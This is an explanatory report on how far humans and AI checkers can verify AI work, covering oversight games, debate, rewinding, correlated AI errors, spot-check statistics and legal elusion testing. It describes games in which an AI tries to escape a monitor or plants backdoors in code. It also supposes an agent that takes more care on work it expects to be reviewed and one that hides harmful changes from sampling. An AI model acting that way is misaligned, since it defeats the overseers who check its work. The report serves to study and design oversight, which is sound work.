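An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and about a 9% chance if its own rating is 400 points lower. Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, both calculated from its results in that game. It also has a rating for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. As general ability increases, a model's rating in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises, then levels off when further ability no longer helps.

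The table gives the overseer's chance of success when the final opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability. In all four games, the chance is lower against stronger systems.

| Game | The overseer's task | As general ability rises | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mafia** | Five villagers discuss who the hidden killer is and vote | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| **Debate** | A judge decides which of two arguing models is right | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
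| **Backdoor Code** | An auditor looks for a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, the opponent faster | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | The monitor improves, the escaping AI doesn't | 9.4% |

These figures account for oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose both sides' ratings in a game equal their general ability. One stage across the 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time. Two stages of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed 6% of the time. If the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, one stage succeeds 50% of the time and two stages both succeed 58% of the time. In this example, extra stages help only when the game favours the overseer.

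None of these percentages estimates how often a human expert would succeed. Engineers have no Chatbot Arena ratings, so nobody can say whether a model is 400 points ahead of them. Engineers can also run the code, ask a colleague and come back to it the next day. Engels and colleagues say that their planted faults are often obvious to people, so the 10% in Backdoor Code is probably too low for an engineer examining the same programs. But real attacks can spread across many files, which would make them harder to find. In Wargames, a third model decides whether the AI has escaped, so the result partly depends on what that model judges plausible. In all four games the opponent is also trying to win, whereas an agent that misreads a refund policy has made an unintentional mistake.

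The games are more useful for thinking about what happens when only one side improves. Human experts without AI help don't get better with each new model release, so the result depends on whether their opponent does. More capable opponents did no better in Debate and Wargames, but they did do better in Mafia and Backdoor Code. If work by AI agents is similar, the share that a fixed group of experts can verify could fall for some kinds of task and hold steady for others, even as the same model improves at all of them.

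### Who will be able to review?

Using AI may even make experts worse at checking its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster. Bodkin and colleagues quote the conclusion that AI use "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities", all of which a reviewer needs. However, the experiment was short and tested only how people learn a new library, and participants who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code.

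People who already have a skill may lose some of it after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

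The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else could have caused the drop. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may be less thorough. The doctors were also looking for adenomas themselves, not checking an AI's findings. But a reviewer who relies on an AI to point out faults could lose skill in a similar way, and would then be less likely to notice what the AI missed.

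Over time, there may also be fewer experts to check AI work. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts by doing routine work for years, so automating junior jobs removes the training of future reviewers, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior professionals turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. These are predictions from a theoretical model, without data on how many experts any profession has lost.

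If they are right, the damage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a company has 40 senior reviewers, two of whom retire each year, and it takes eight years to train a replacement. If the company stops hiring juniors today, people already in training will replace the retirees for the next eight years, so a measurement taken in that time would show no decline. The number of reviewers will then fall by two a year and reach 20 after another ten years.

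Training might also get faster. Catalini and colleagues expect AI simulations to let people practise more and reach mastery sooner. In a month, a trainee could review a hundred programs with planted faults and find out immediately which faults they missed, while a junior engineer in an ordinary job might see a serious fault only a few times a year. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of practice can replace years of real work.

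### The case for a rising share

There are good reasons to expect the verifiable share to rise as models improve. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave detailed logs and written reasoning, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's. A company can monitor an agent continuously, but doing the same to employees would be impractical, and they would not accept it. Engineers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on review. AI can also help build better checking tools.

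Fewer errors would also reduce the number of reviews needed, because experts often have to review faulty work twice. If half of all changes come back for a second review, 100 changes need 150 reviews, compared with 105 if only 5% come back.

More of the work could also come with formal proofs, as the Riemann hypothesis did, if AI makes them cheap enough for ordinary software.

Together, these developments could offset most of the eightfold rise in output. Suppose half of the payments company's 800 changes come with a formal proof, and an engineer needs 3 minutes to check each specification. Suppose also that better tools cut the review time for each of the other changes from 60 minutes to 20. Checking everything would then take 153 hours. With the same 100 hours, the engineers could check all 400 changes that have proofs and 240 of the others, or 80% of the total. If they also moved 53 hours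 a month from writing code to reviewing it, coverage would return to 100%.

Chan and colleagues compare AI oversight tools to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in machine instructions. Very few developers now read the instructions a compiler produces, and hardly anyone thinks they should. The comparison works well for translating a precise specification into code, but it is less convincing for an agent that has to work out what a vague request means, because a compiler follows fixed rules that people have tested for decades.

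It is also uncertain how much of this will happen. A company could use the engineers' free time to produce more code, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Nor have errors become rare on ordinary work. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

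AI work could also become safer while the verifiable share falls, because better models make fewer errors. Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 outputs are faulty and reviewers catch 70% of them, so 60 get through. A better model produces 50 faulty outputs per 1,000, but the faults are subtler and reviewers catch half, so 25 get through. If a company counts work as verifiable only when reviewers catch at least 70% of faulty outputs, this work no longer qualifies, even though fewer faulty outputs reach users.

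### What would settle the question

The two views predict different changes in review time. If tools and logs help reviewers more than harder work slows them down, reviewers should reach the same detection and false alarm rates in less time with each new model, and checking time should fall at least as fast as output per reviewer grows. If the added difficulty outweighs that help, reviewers should need more time, and on some tasks extra time should stop helping.

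A company could test this by giving the same requests to an old model and a new one, then having reviewers check the outputs without knowing which model produced them. Some reviewers would get an hour per output and others a day. Suppose they catch 80% of the old model's faults in an hour but only 50% of the new model's. If reviewers with a day catch 80% of the new model's faults, the company needs more reviewing hours or faster tools. If they still catch only 50%, more time won't help. To calculate these percentages, the company would need to know which outputs were faulty. That is difficult for the new model's subtlest errors, so the company would have to plant some faults itself.

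It would also have to test reviewers periodically without AI help, including people who trained after AI tools became common. If newer engineers catch fewer faults than earlier ones did at the same career stage, the supply of reviewing skill is shrinking even if the number of engineers stays the same.

Nobody has published long-term data on the share of AI work that experts can verify. The code review records that Bodkin and colleagues analysed cover only four quarters, and they show what people reviewed rather than what they could verify. METR's series goes back to models from 2019, but it measures what AI can do, not how much of that work an expert could check.

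## Does splitting up the work or giving reviewers AI help bring more within reach?

As AI outputs get longer and harder, a single expert may have neither the time nor the knowledge to check one. Reviewers can divide an output into pieces small enough for one person to judge, or use another AI to help find faults.

### Splitting a report into claims

Suppose an AI system writes an 80-page report recommending that the payments company expand into a new country. An editor divides it into 100 claims. A lawyer checks the claim that a licence takes nine months, and an accountant checks the claim that each payment would cost four cents to process. Neither has to read the rest of the report. Other reviewers then check the links between claims. They take the costs and fees as given and check whether these would produce a profit in the third year, and whether that profit justifies the risks.

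Checking the claims at 10 minutes each takes nearly 17 hours of expert time, and splitting up the report doesn't necessarily reduce that total. But ten people could finish in under two hours, and each would need to know only one field. This approach, called decomposition, helps most with work that is too long or too broad for one reviewer.

One limit is that small errors add up. If reviewers judge each of the 100 claims with 99% reliability, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 verdicts are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For that chance to reach 90%, they could misjudge only about one claim in 950. If three people judged every claim and their mistakes were independent of each other's, taking the majority verdict would raise the chance from 37% to 97%, but it would take three times as much work.

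Despite the 37% figure, reviewers have a 99% chance of catching a false claim if the report has only one. The bigger problem is false alarms. If the report has no false claims, reviewers have a 63% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one true claim, so someone has to look at the rejected claims again.

The other limit is that some faults don't show up in any single part of the work. The revenue chapter might assume a 2% fee while the chapter on competitors assumes that the company will cut its fee to 1%. Each assumption is reasonable alone, so a reviewer will notice the conflict only by comparing the two chapters. An omission is even harder to find. If the report never mentions that the country plans to ban foreign payment companies, reviewers could check all 100 of its claims without finding a false one.

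The best evidence that splitting up work helps people comes from an experiment in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 wrote programs for contest problems and split them into short functions, each with a description of its purpose. Thirty programmers then spent a total of 177 hours repairing faulty programs. Non-experts fully repaired 30% of the original programs and 63% of the split ones, while experts repaired 57% and 90%. Non-experts with split programs therefore did about as well as experts with the original ones. Splitting made little difference on easy problems.

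This experiment measured repair rather than verification, because every program was faulty and nobody had to decide whether to accept one. The results therefore don't include a false alarm rate. Some ways of splitting a program also helped more than others, and people were no better than chance at predicting which of two splits would help more.

In a later trial, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a model split questions into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to people. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for long texts, 18 for Humanity's Last Exam and 10 for factual research, though each gain comes from 30 questions or fewer. Accuracy didn't improve on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the subtasks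 covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI was being deceptive, which is a property of the conversation as a whole.

### Critiques and debate

An AI can also help reviewers find flaws. One model produces an answer, a second writes a critique that names a specific flaw, and the reviewer checks whether the flaw is real. This can save a lot of time, because that check is often quick.

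*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether critiques help weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in the share of right answers it rejected. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable further effect. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critique to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that reviewers should check the critiques they are given.

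In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI models defend opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. The hope is that a false argument is harder to defend than to expose.

In theory, the judge may have to check only one step. Suppose one AI carries out a calculation with a million simple steps, each combining two yes-or-no values, and writes down the result of every step. The other AI picks one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If the final answer is wrong, at least one recorded result must be wrong given that step's inputs, so there is always a real error for the other AI to point to if it is honest. The judge will find no error if every step is right, whichever one the other AI picks.

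Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read at most log₂(number of steps) + 3 binary digits. For a million steps that is about 23 digits, of which 20 identify the disputed step and 3 give its two inputs and its result. Doubling the number of steps adds only one digit.

This would also keep small errors from building up, since the judge makes one decision instead of a hundred. But the proof assumes that one of the two AIs is honest and can find the faulty step, and that the judge always judges that step correctly. A dishonest debater might make an argument too convoluted for its opponent to find the flaw. The report on expanding abroad also doesn't consist of a million steps that each follow a fixed rule, and its worst fault may be an omission.

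Experiments with people have found smaller benefits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether non-experts could choose the true statement from a true and a false one about unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. Accuracy was about 50% after a conversation with a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

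An accuracy of 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started 10 points lower than the group with one adviser. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so chance could explain the 9-point gap between their final scores. The best result, 65%, came from combining several people's verdicts and giving the confident ones more weight. Accuracy did not improve when the judges discussed the debate with one another afterwards.

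An adviser that is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline, because a company's AI normally gives the answer it rates as most likely, and that answer is often right. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using debate or a similar method did better than people who consulted a leading AI model that chose its own answer.

### Rewinding the AI

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid assuming that one of the AIs is honest. Whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later, leaving it with no memory of anything in between. An overseer could use this to ask the model many questions, each as if it were the first.

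Suppose an AI reports whether a collection of 10,000 customer reviews is mostly favourable, and each review requires a human judgment. The AI first prepares a complete record of its work, including its judgment of each review, and encodes it so that a few entries are enough to test whether the record leads to the reported result. The checker asks for one entry, resets the AI to the moment when it finished the record, and asks for another. Because the AI can't adapt an answer to the other questions, it can cheat no more easily than if the record had been fixed in advance. The checker also picks some of the 10,000 judgments at random and compares them with what a person would say.

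This last step works only if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgments changed. If changing any 1% of them would not affect the result, a false result requires more than 100 false judgments. A random sample of 110 would then include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time.

The proof guarantees that an honest AI always passes and that a dishonest one, however powerful, gets a false result accepted at most a third of the time. Ten independent repetitions would reduce that chance to about one in 59,000. The number of human judgments needed depends on how robust the result is and hardly at all on the length of the calculation.

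The guarantee fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind. It also requires an exact description of the calculation, which the checker has to process once in advance. And many important questions aren't robust. Guan, Kalai and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads a company's records to determine which laws the company has broken. A single email might settle that, and changing the judgment about that email would reverse the answer.

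They tested the method with a simple program that recognises handwritten digits in place of the human judge. In calculations with up to 67 million such judgments, the checker needed about 76, with roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. Statistically, so few checks can give that much certainty only if the result would survive changes to about 30% of the judgments. If it would survive changes to only 1%, the checker would need nearly 2,800 for the same certainty. That would still save people a huge amount of work if they had to make the judgments, but nobody has yet tried the method with human judges.

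### Fact-checking with AI help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a more ordinary task, deciding whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The study used 1,918 sentences with trusted verdicts. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

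The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority verdict for only those sentences corrected a net of about 30 verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than the AI or the majority achieved alone.

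Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. The table compares each group's accuracy with that of people who had no help.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Search results** | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| **Search results and quotations** | Better | No clear effect |
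| **Verdict alone** | Better | No clear effect |
| **Verdict and confidence** | Better | Worse |
| **Quotations, reasoning and verdict** | Better | Worse |
| **Two opposing cases, as in a debate** | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When Jain and colleagues collected more verdicts with this kind of help and took the majority, accuracy reached 84.5% on the uncertain sentences and rose to 91.3% on the full set.

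Some of that last gain probably came from practice. In a later round, when many participants had more experience, sending the uncertain sentences to people who had no help gave 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full work with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

The method also does not correct mistakes the AI makes confidently. Based on the published percentages, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that nobody was asked to check. These are three-quarters of the errors that remain at 91.3% accuracy.

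In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people saw the AI's answer before they did their own research. The first experiment gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the chatbot was usually right, and its initial answers were right on three of the four. People were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards, still below the chatbot's 75%. Half of them also read arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the chatbot had got wrong.

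The second experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each and about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw the AI's answers, and one group also received AI-written suggestions about what to investigate. That group scored 73%, while the other scored 74%. Ten other people did the task without AI and also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers. The freelancers' growing confidence in wrong answers, mentioned earlier, is an example of confirmation bias, and it occurred even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer.

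The two papers seem to conflict, but differences between their experiments may explain why. On the uncertain sentences, Jain and colleagues' participants already did better than the AI, and the most useful help gave them evidence without a verdict. Recchia and colleagues' participants started out barely better than chance and saw the verdict first. None of these experiments used people qualified to approve the work, and experts might be harder to mislead.

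Still, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same over-reliance on AI in tasks closer to AI oversight. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight sets of questions, including some about spotting deception and unsafe plans. Some people were helped by seeing several possible answers, and others by having questions split into subtasks. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with several answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on questions that the AI got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from about 36% to about 21% with either kind of help. They also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans, 81% with several answers and 85% with subtasks, compared with 90% without help. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so other differences between the groups may explain part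 of the drop.

Shi and colleagues also found that using confidence to decide which questions to send to people rarely worked as well as it had for fact-checking. Choosing the right source, AI or human, every time would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65% to 78%, but the methods they tried were on average slightly less accurate than the better source alone. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from a similar method, because their model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

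### When AI checks AI

AI can also do the checking by itself, as it already does for much new code. In *VeRA* (2026), a single AI judge checked 195 answers to 58 problems and caught 82% of the wrong ones, with a false alarm rate of 48%. A debate between AI models caught 98%, with a false alarm rate of 36%, but it needed up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one.

An AI checker can examine every output, so a company could report that it checks 100% of its AI's work. But the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. Suppose engineers read half of 1,000 changes and catch 70% of the faults in that half. If 100 of the changes are faulty, they catch 35 and miss 65. The company then replaces them with an AI that reads all 1,000 changes and caught 80% of the faults planted to test it, so the company expects it to miss 20. But 60 of the real faults come from a misunderstanding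 that both AIs have, and the checker catches none of those. It catches 80% of the other 40, or 32, so it misses 68 in total, three more than the engineers did.

AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. An AI judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer as right whenever it would have given the same wrong answer.

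Adding AI judges helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated that ten judges built from smaller models gave as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right more than 90% of the time on one test, but together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

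A different type of checker may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of AI judge, so using one to back up the other helped little. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that looking for disagreement isn't enough because it misses errors that all the judges endorse.

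Disagreement can still reveal errors that the models don't share. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) had one model answer a question, then measured how much probability a second model assigned to each word of the answer. For example, if the first model wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second should assign "1942" a low probability. On a standard set of exam questions, a random wrong answer scored as more suspicious than a random right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% using the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. Two models of the same size could check each other well if they came from different families.

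The score rose sharply when only the first model was wrong, but far less when both were. For one pair of models with almost equal accuracy, the score did worse than guessing on a trivia test, at 42%. One would expect this failure if the models shared blind spots. Gorbett and Jana used only small models and older tests, so their 73% figure may not apply to the leading models, whose errors overlap more.

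Hossain and colleagues found that leading and smaller models had few errors in common, so a weaker checker might sometimes add more than a second leading model. A person might also add more. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of people and AI overlapped less than those of two leading AI models, and people without help were right on 12.7% of the questions when the AI was wrong.

### Counting assisted and unaided checks separately

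A single detection rate can hide a loss of this independent judgment. Suppose engineers review 100 faulty changes with and without an AI assistant that flags 80 of them.

| Who checks | Caught, of the 80 the assistant flags | Caught, of the 20 it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineers alone** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Engineers with the assistant** | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| **Assistant alone** | 80 | 0 | 80 |

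The assistant raises the engineers' detection rate from 60% to 80%. If the company's standard is 75% and the false alarm rate is acceptable, this class of work now counts towards the verifiable share. But the engineers catch no more faults than the assistant does alone, and they catch only 3 of the 20 it misses, compared with 10 when they worked without it.

The company should therefore publish separate verifiable shares for engineers working alone and engineers working with a named assistant. It should also report how many of the assistant's misses the engineers catch, and how engineers and the assistant together compare with the assistant alone. Work that only an AI has checked belongs in a separate category, because no qualified reviewer has examined it. If the company changes the assistant, it has to measure the assisted share again.

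The company can collect both decisions in one session by asking engineers to record one before they see the assistant's findings and another afterwards. Engineers may be reluctant to change a decision they have just written down, so the company should also have some of them use the assistant from the start and compare the results.

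## What can spot checks establish about work that nobody has read?

An AI checker can read every change but may miss the same mistakes as the coding agent. Engineers have time to read only some of the changes, so in a spot check they examine a small sample closely and use the result to judge the rest.

Suppose the payments company's agents have merged 10,000 changes that nobody has read, and 10% of them contain a serious fault. An engineer who picks one at random has a 90% chance of picking a sound one. The chance of picking two sound ones is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of picking 22 is 0.9²², or about 10%. So 22 checks have a 90% chance of turning up at least one fault. If a fraction *p* of the outputs are faulty and someone checks *n* of them, then:

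*chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

The total number of changes hardly matters. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 22 checks work as well for 10 million changes as for 10,000.

The formula holds only if reviewers notice every fault in the work they check. If they notice only half, each check has a 5% chance of exposing a fault, and they need 45 checks for a 90% chance of exposing at least one. A company therefore has to know its reviewers' detection rate, which it can estimate by planting errors.

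Rarer faults also take more checks to find. The table extends one by Bodkin and colleagues and assumes that reviewers miss nothing.

| Share of outputs with a fault | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| **10%** | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| **5%** | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| **1%** | 69 | 230 | 459 |

A sample can be large enough to reveal a problem but too small to show precisely how common it is. If 2 of the 22 changes are faulty, the best estimate of the fault rate is 9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 29%.

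### When the checks find nothing

If engineers check 300 random changes and all of them are sound, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. If 1% of all changes were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain no faults only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the fault rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* checks without a fault. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and said it holds for more than 30 cases. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies it to proofreading. Someone who finds no typos in 20 pages can conclude only that fewer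 than 15% of the pages contain a typo.

The limit is looser if reviewers miss faults. With a detection rate of 50%, 300 clean checks put the fault rate below about 2%.

The most likely rate may also be much lower than the upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the new data with what people already know. If an older model made one serious fault per 1,000 similar changes, a company that assumes a rate of 1% after 300 clean checks might misdirect its engineers' time. But the company has to judge whether the older model's record is a good guide to the new one.

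Spot checks are little use against a disastrous fault that occurs once in a million outputs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would have to check three million outputs and find no such fault. At an hour each, that would take one person working full time about 1,500 years. A sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including such a fault. Even engineers who checked a tenth of all outputs would have a 90% chance of missing a single disastrous fault. The company would do better to check every change that could cause a disaster, such as those that affect who can authorise a transfer, or to limit the damage such a change could do.

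### Choosing what to check

A purely random sample can contain very little of the work that matters most. If 100 of 1,000 changes are large new features, a random sample of 50 will include about 5 of them. If 10% of the large changes are faulty, those 5 checks have a 41% chance of finding a fault. In stratified sampling, the company divides the work into groups and samples each one separately. With 25 checks on large changes and 25 on small ones, the chance of finding a fault among the large ones rises to 93%.

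The company then has to weight the results. Suppose engineers find faults in 5 of the 25 large changes and 1 of the 25 small ones. That is 12% of the sample, but the estimated rate for all 1,000 changes is 5.6%, because nine-tenths of them are small.

Risk-based sampling can find more faults by checking the work that looks most likely to be faulty. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 changes are faulty, and software flags 100 changes as risky, including 30 of the faulty ones. Checking 50 of the flagged changes will find about 15 faults, compared with 2 or 3 for a random sample of 50 from all 1,000.

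But engineers learn nothing from those checks about faults in changes that the software doesn't flag. Suppose a new model makes 100 faulty changes in the next 1,000, and the software flags only 10 of them among its 100 risky changes. Fifty checks on flagged changes will now find about 5 faults, down from 15, so the company will think the work has improved even though the number of faults has doubled. If engineers also check 20 random changes a month, they will find about 24 faults in a year at the new rate, compared with 12 at the old one. Bodkin and colleagues also want some random or stratified selection, with its results reported separately from those of risk-based checks.

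All of these calculations fail if the AI system behaves differently when it expects a check. Suppose an agent is told which of its tasks a person will review, and it makes faults in 1% of those tasks and 10% of the rest. Engineers who check only the tasks marked for review will measure a fault rate of 1%, however many they check. The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone. It might have learned to take more care with work that people examine because its training rewarded good results only on that work.

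The company can prevent much of this by choosing the sample at random after the agent has finished and giving every kind of work some chance of selection. This gives a fair estimate of the overall fault rate but weak protection against an agent that deliberately hides a few harmful changes. If engineers check 1% of the work and recognise every harmful change they see, an agent that hides five of them has a 95% chance of going undetected.

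### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers have used spot checks on unread work for years. In an American lawsuit, each side has to give the other the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and there may be millions to search. Lawyers use search terms or software to pick out documents that look relevant, and discard the rest, which are called the null set. To estimate how many relevant documents they missed, they read a random sample of the null set. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate. Multiplying it by the size of the null set gives the estimated number of missed documents.

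A patent dispute between two companies, Deal Genius and O2COOL, shows how hard the result can be to interpret. Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* describes a test in which Deal Genius read 2,397 discarded documents and found 2 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The discarded pile later grew to 662,502 documents, so the same rate implies about 550 missed documents (Favro rounds the rate first and gets 530). With only 2 relevant documents in the sample, the true number could plausibly be between about 70 and 2,000. Deal Genius had just repeated its search under a court order and produced 54 documents.

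O2COOL then asked for one more search, which found 28 documents, all relevant. None had been in the sample. Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle the dispute, thought this cast doubt on the test. However, the sample covered less than 0.4% of the pile, so it had about a 90% chance of containing none of those 28 even if Deal Genius had done everything correctly. Favro's other criticism is stronger. Deal Genius had collected two people's entire mailboxes, including years of email outside the scope of the case. The irrelevant email lowered the elusion rate without reducing the number of relevant documents the search had missed. Favro ordered the company to review the results of another search.

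The elusion rate therefore has to be compared with the number of relevant documents the search found. This gives the search's recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* works through a case with about 100,000 discarded documents and 4,000 relevant ones found. A sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains 3 relevant ones, so the search probably missed between 60 and 810, which puts its recall between 83% and 99%. If the search had found only 400 relevant documents, the same sample would put recall between 33% and 87%.

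Sampling only the discarded documents can make recall look too high, because people and software also make mistakes with the documents they review, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018), from a price-fixing case about chicken, describes a method that corrects for this. A lawyer who knows the case reads 3,000 documents without knowing how anyone classified them. The table applies the method to an invented case.

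| Earlier decision | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked relevant** | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 45,000 |
| **Marked irrelevant by a person** | 100,000 | 500 | 25 | 5,000 |
| **Excluded by software, unread** | 500,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 5,000 |

The review found 45,000 of an estimated 55,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 82%. Someone who sampled only the unread documents, and assumed that people had classified all the others correctly, would calculate 91%.

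### What courts accept

Courts ask for a reasonable search, not a perfect one. Under Gilbert's order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the lawyers also have to consider whether the missed documents add anything new.

*Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018) required a random sample of the discarded documents in a case about drug prices. The court accepted a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. The defendants objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it, and the court thought the burden was small for a case of that size.

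Two cases from the summer of 2026 differ over what a party that uses generative AI has to disclose. In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed to test the documents that AI excluded, and the judge entered their agreement as an order. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the order sets a maximum elusion rate (the share of excluded documents that are relevant) of 3%, and the parties have to meet and correct the problem if the rate is higher. Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, calls this limit aggressive, but it can be lenient when AI excludes many documents. If AI excluded 500,000, the limit would allow 15,000 relevant documents to be missed. A search that had found 10,000 relevant documents would then pass with a recall of only 40%. The agreement guards against this by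 also requiring the parties to report recall.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn's AI tool made the final decisions about which documents were relevant, and people checked only samples. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, and the judge denied the request. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs first had to point to a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. The law firm approves of the ruling because courts already apply that rule to older review software. But an elusion estimate is one of the few ways to discover a deficiency in documents that the other side has never seen. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) advises lawyers to agree on such disclosures at the start of a case.

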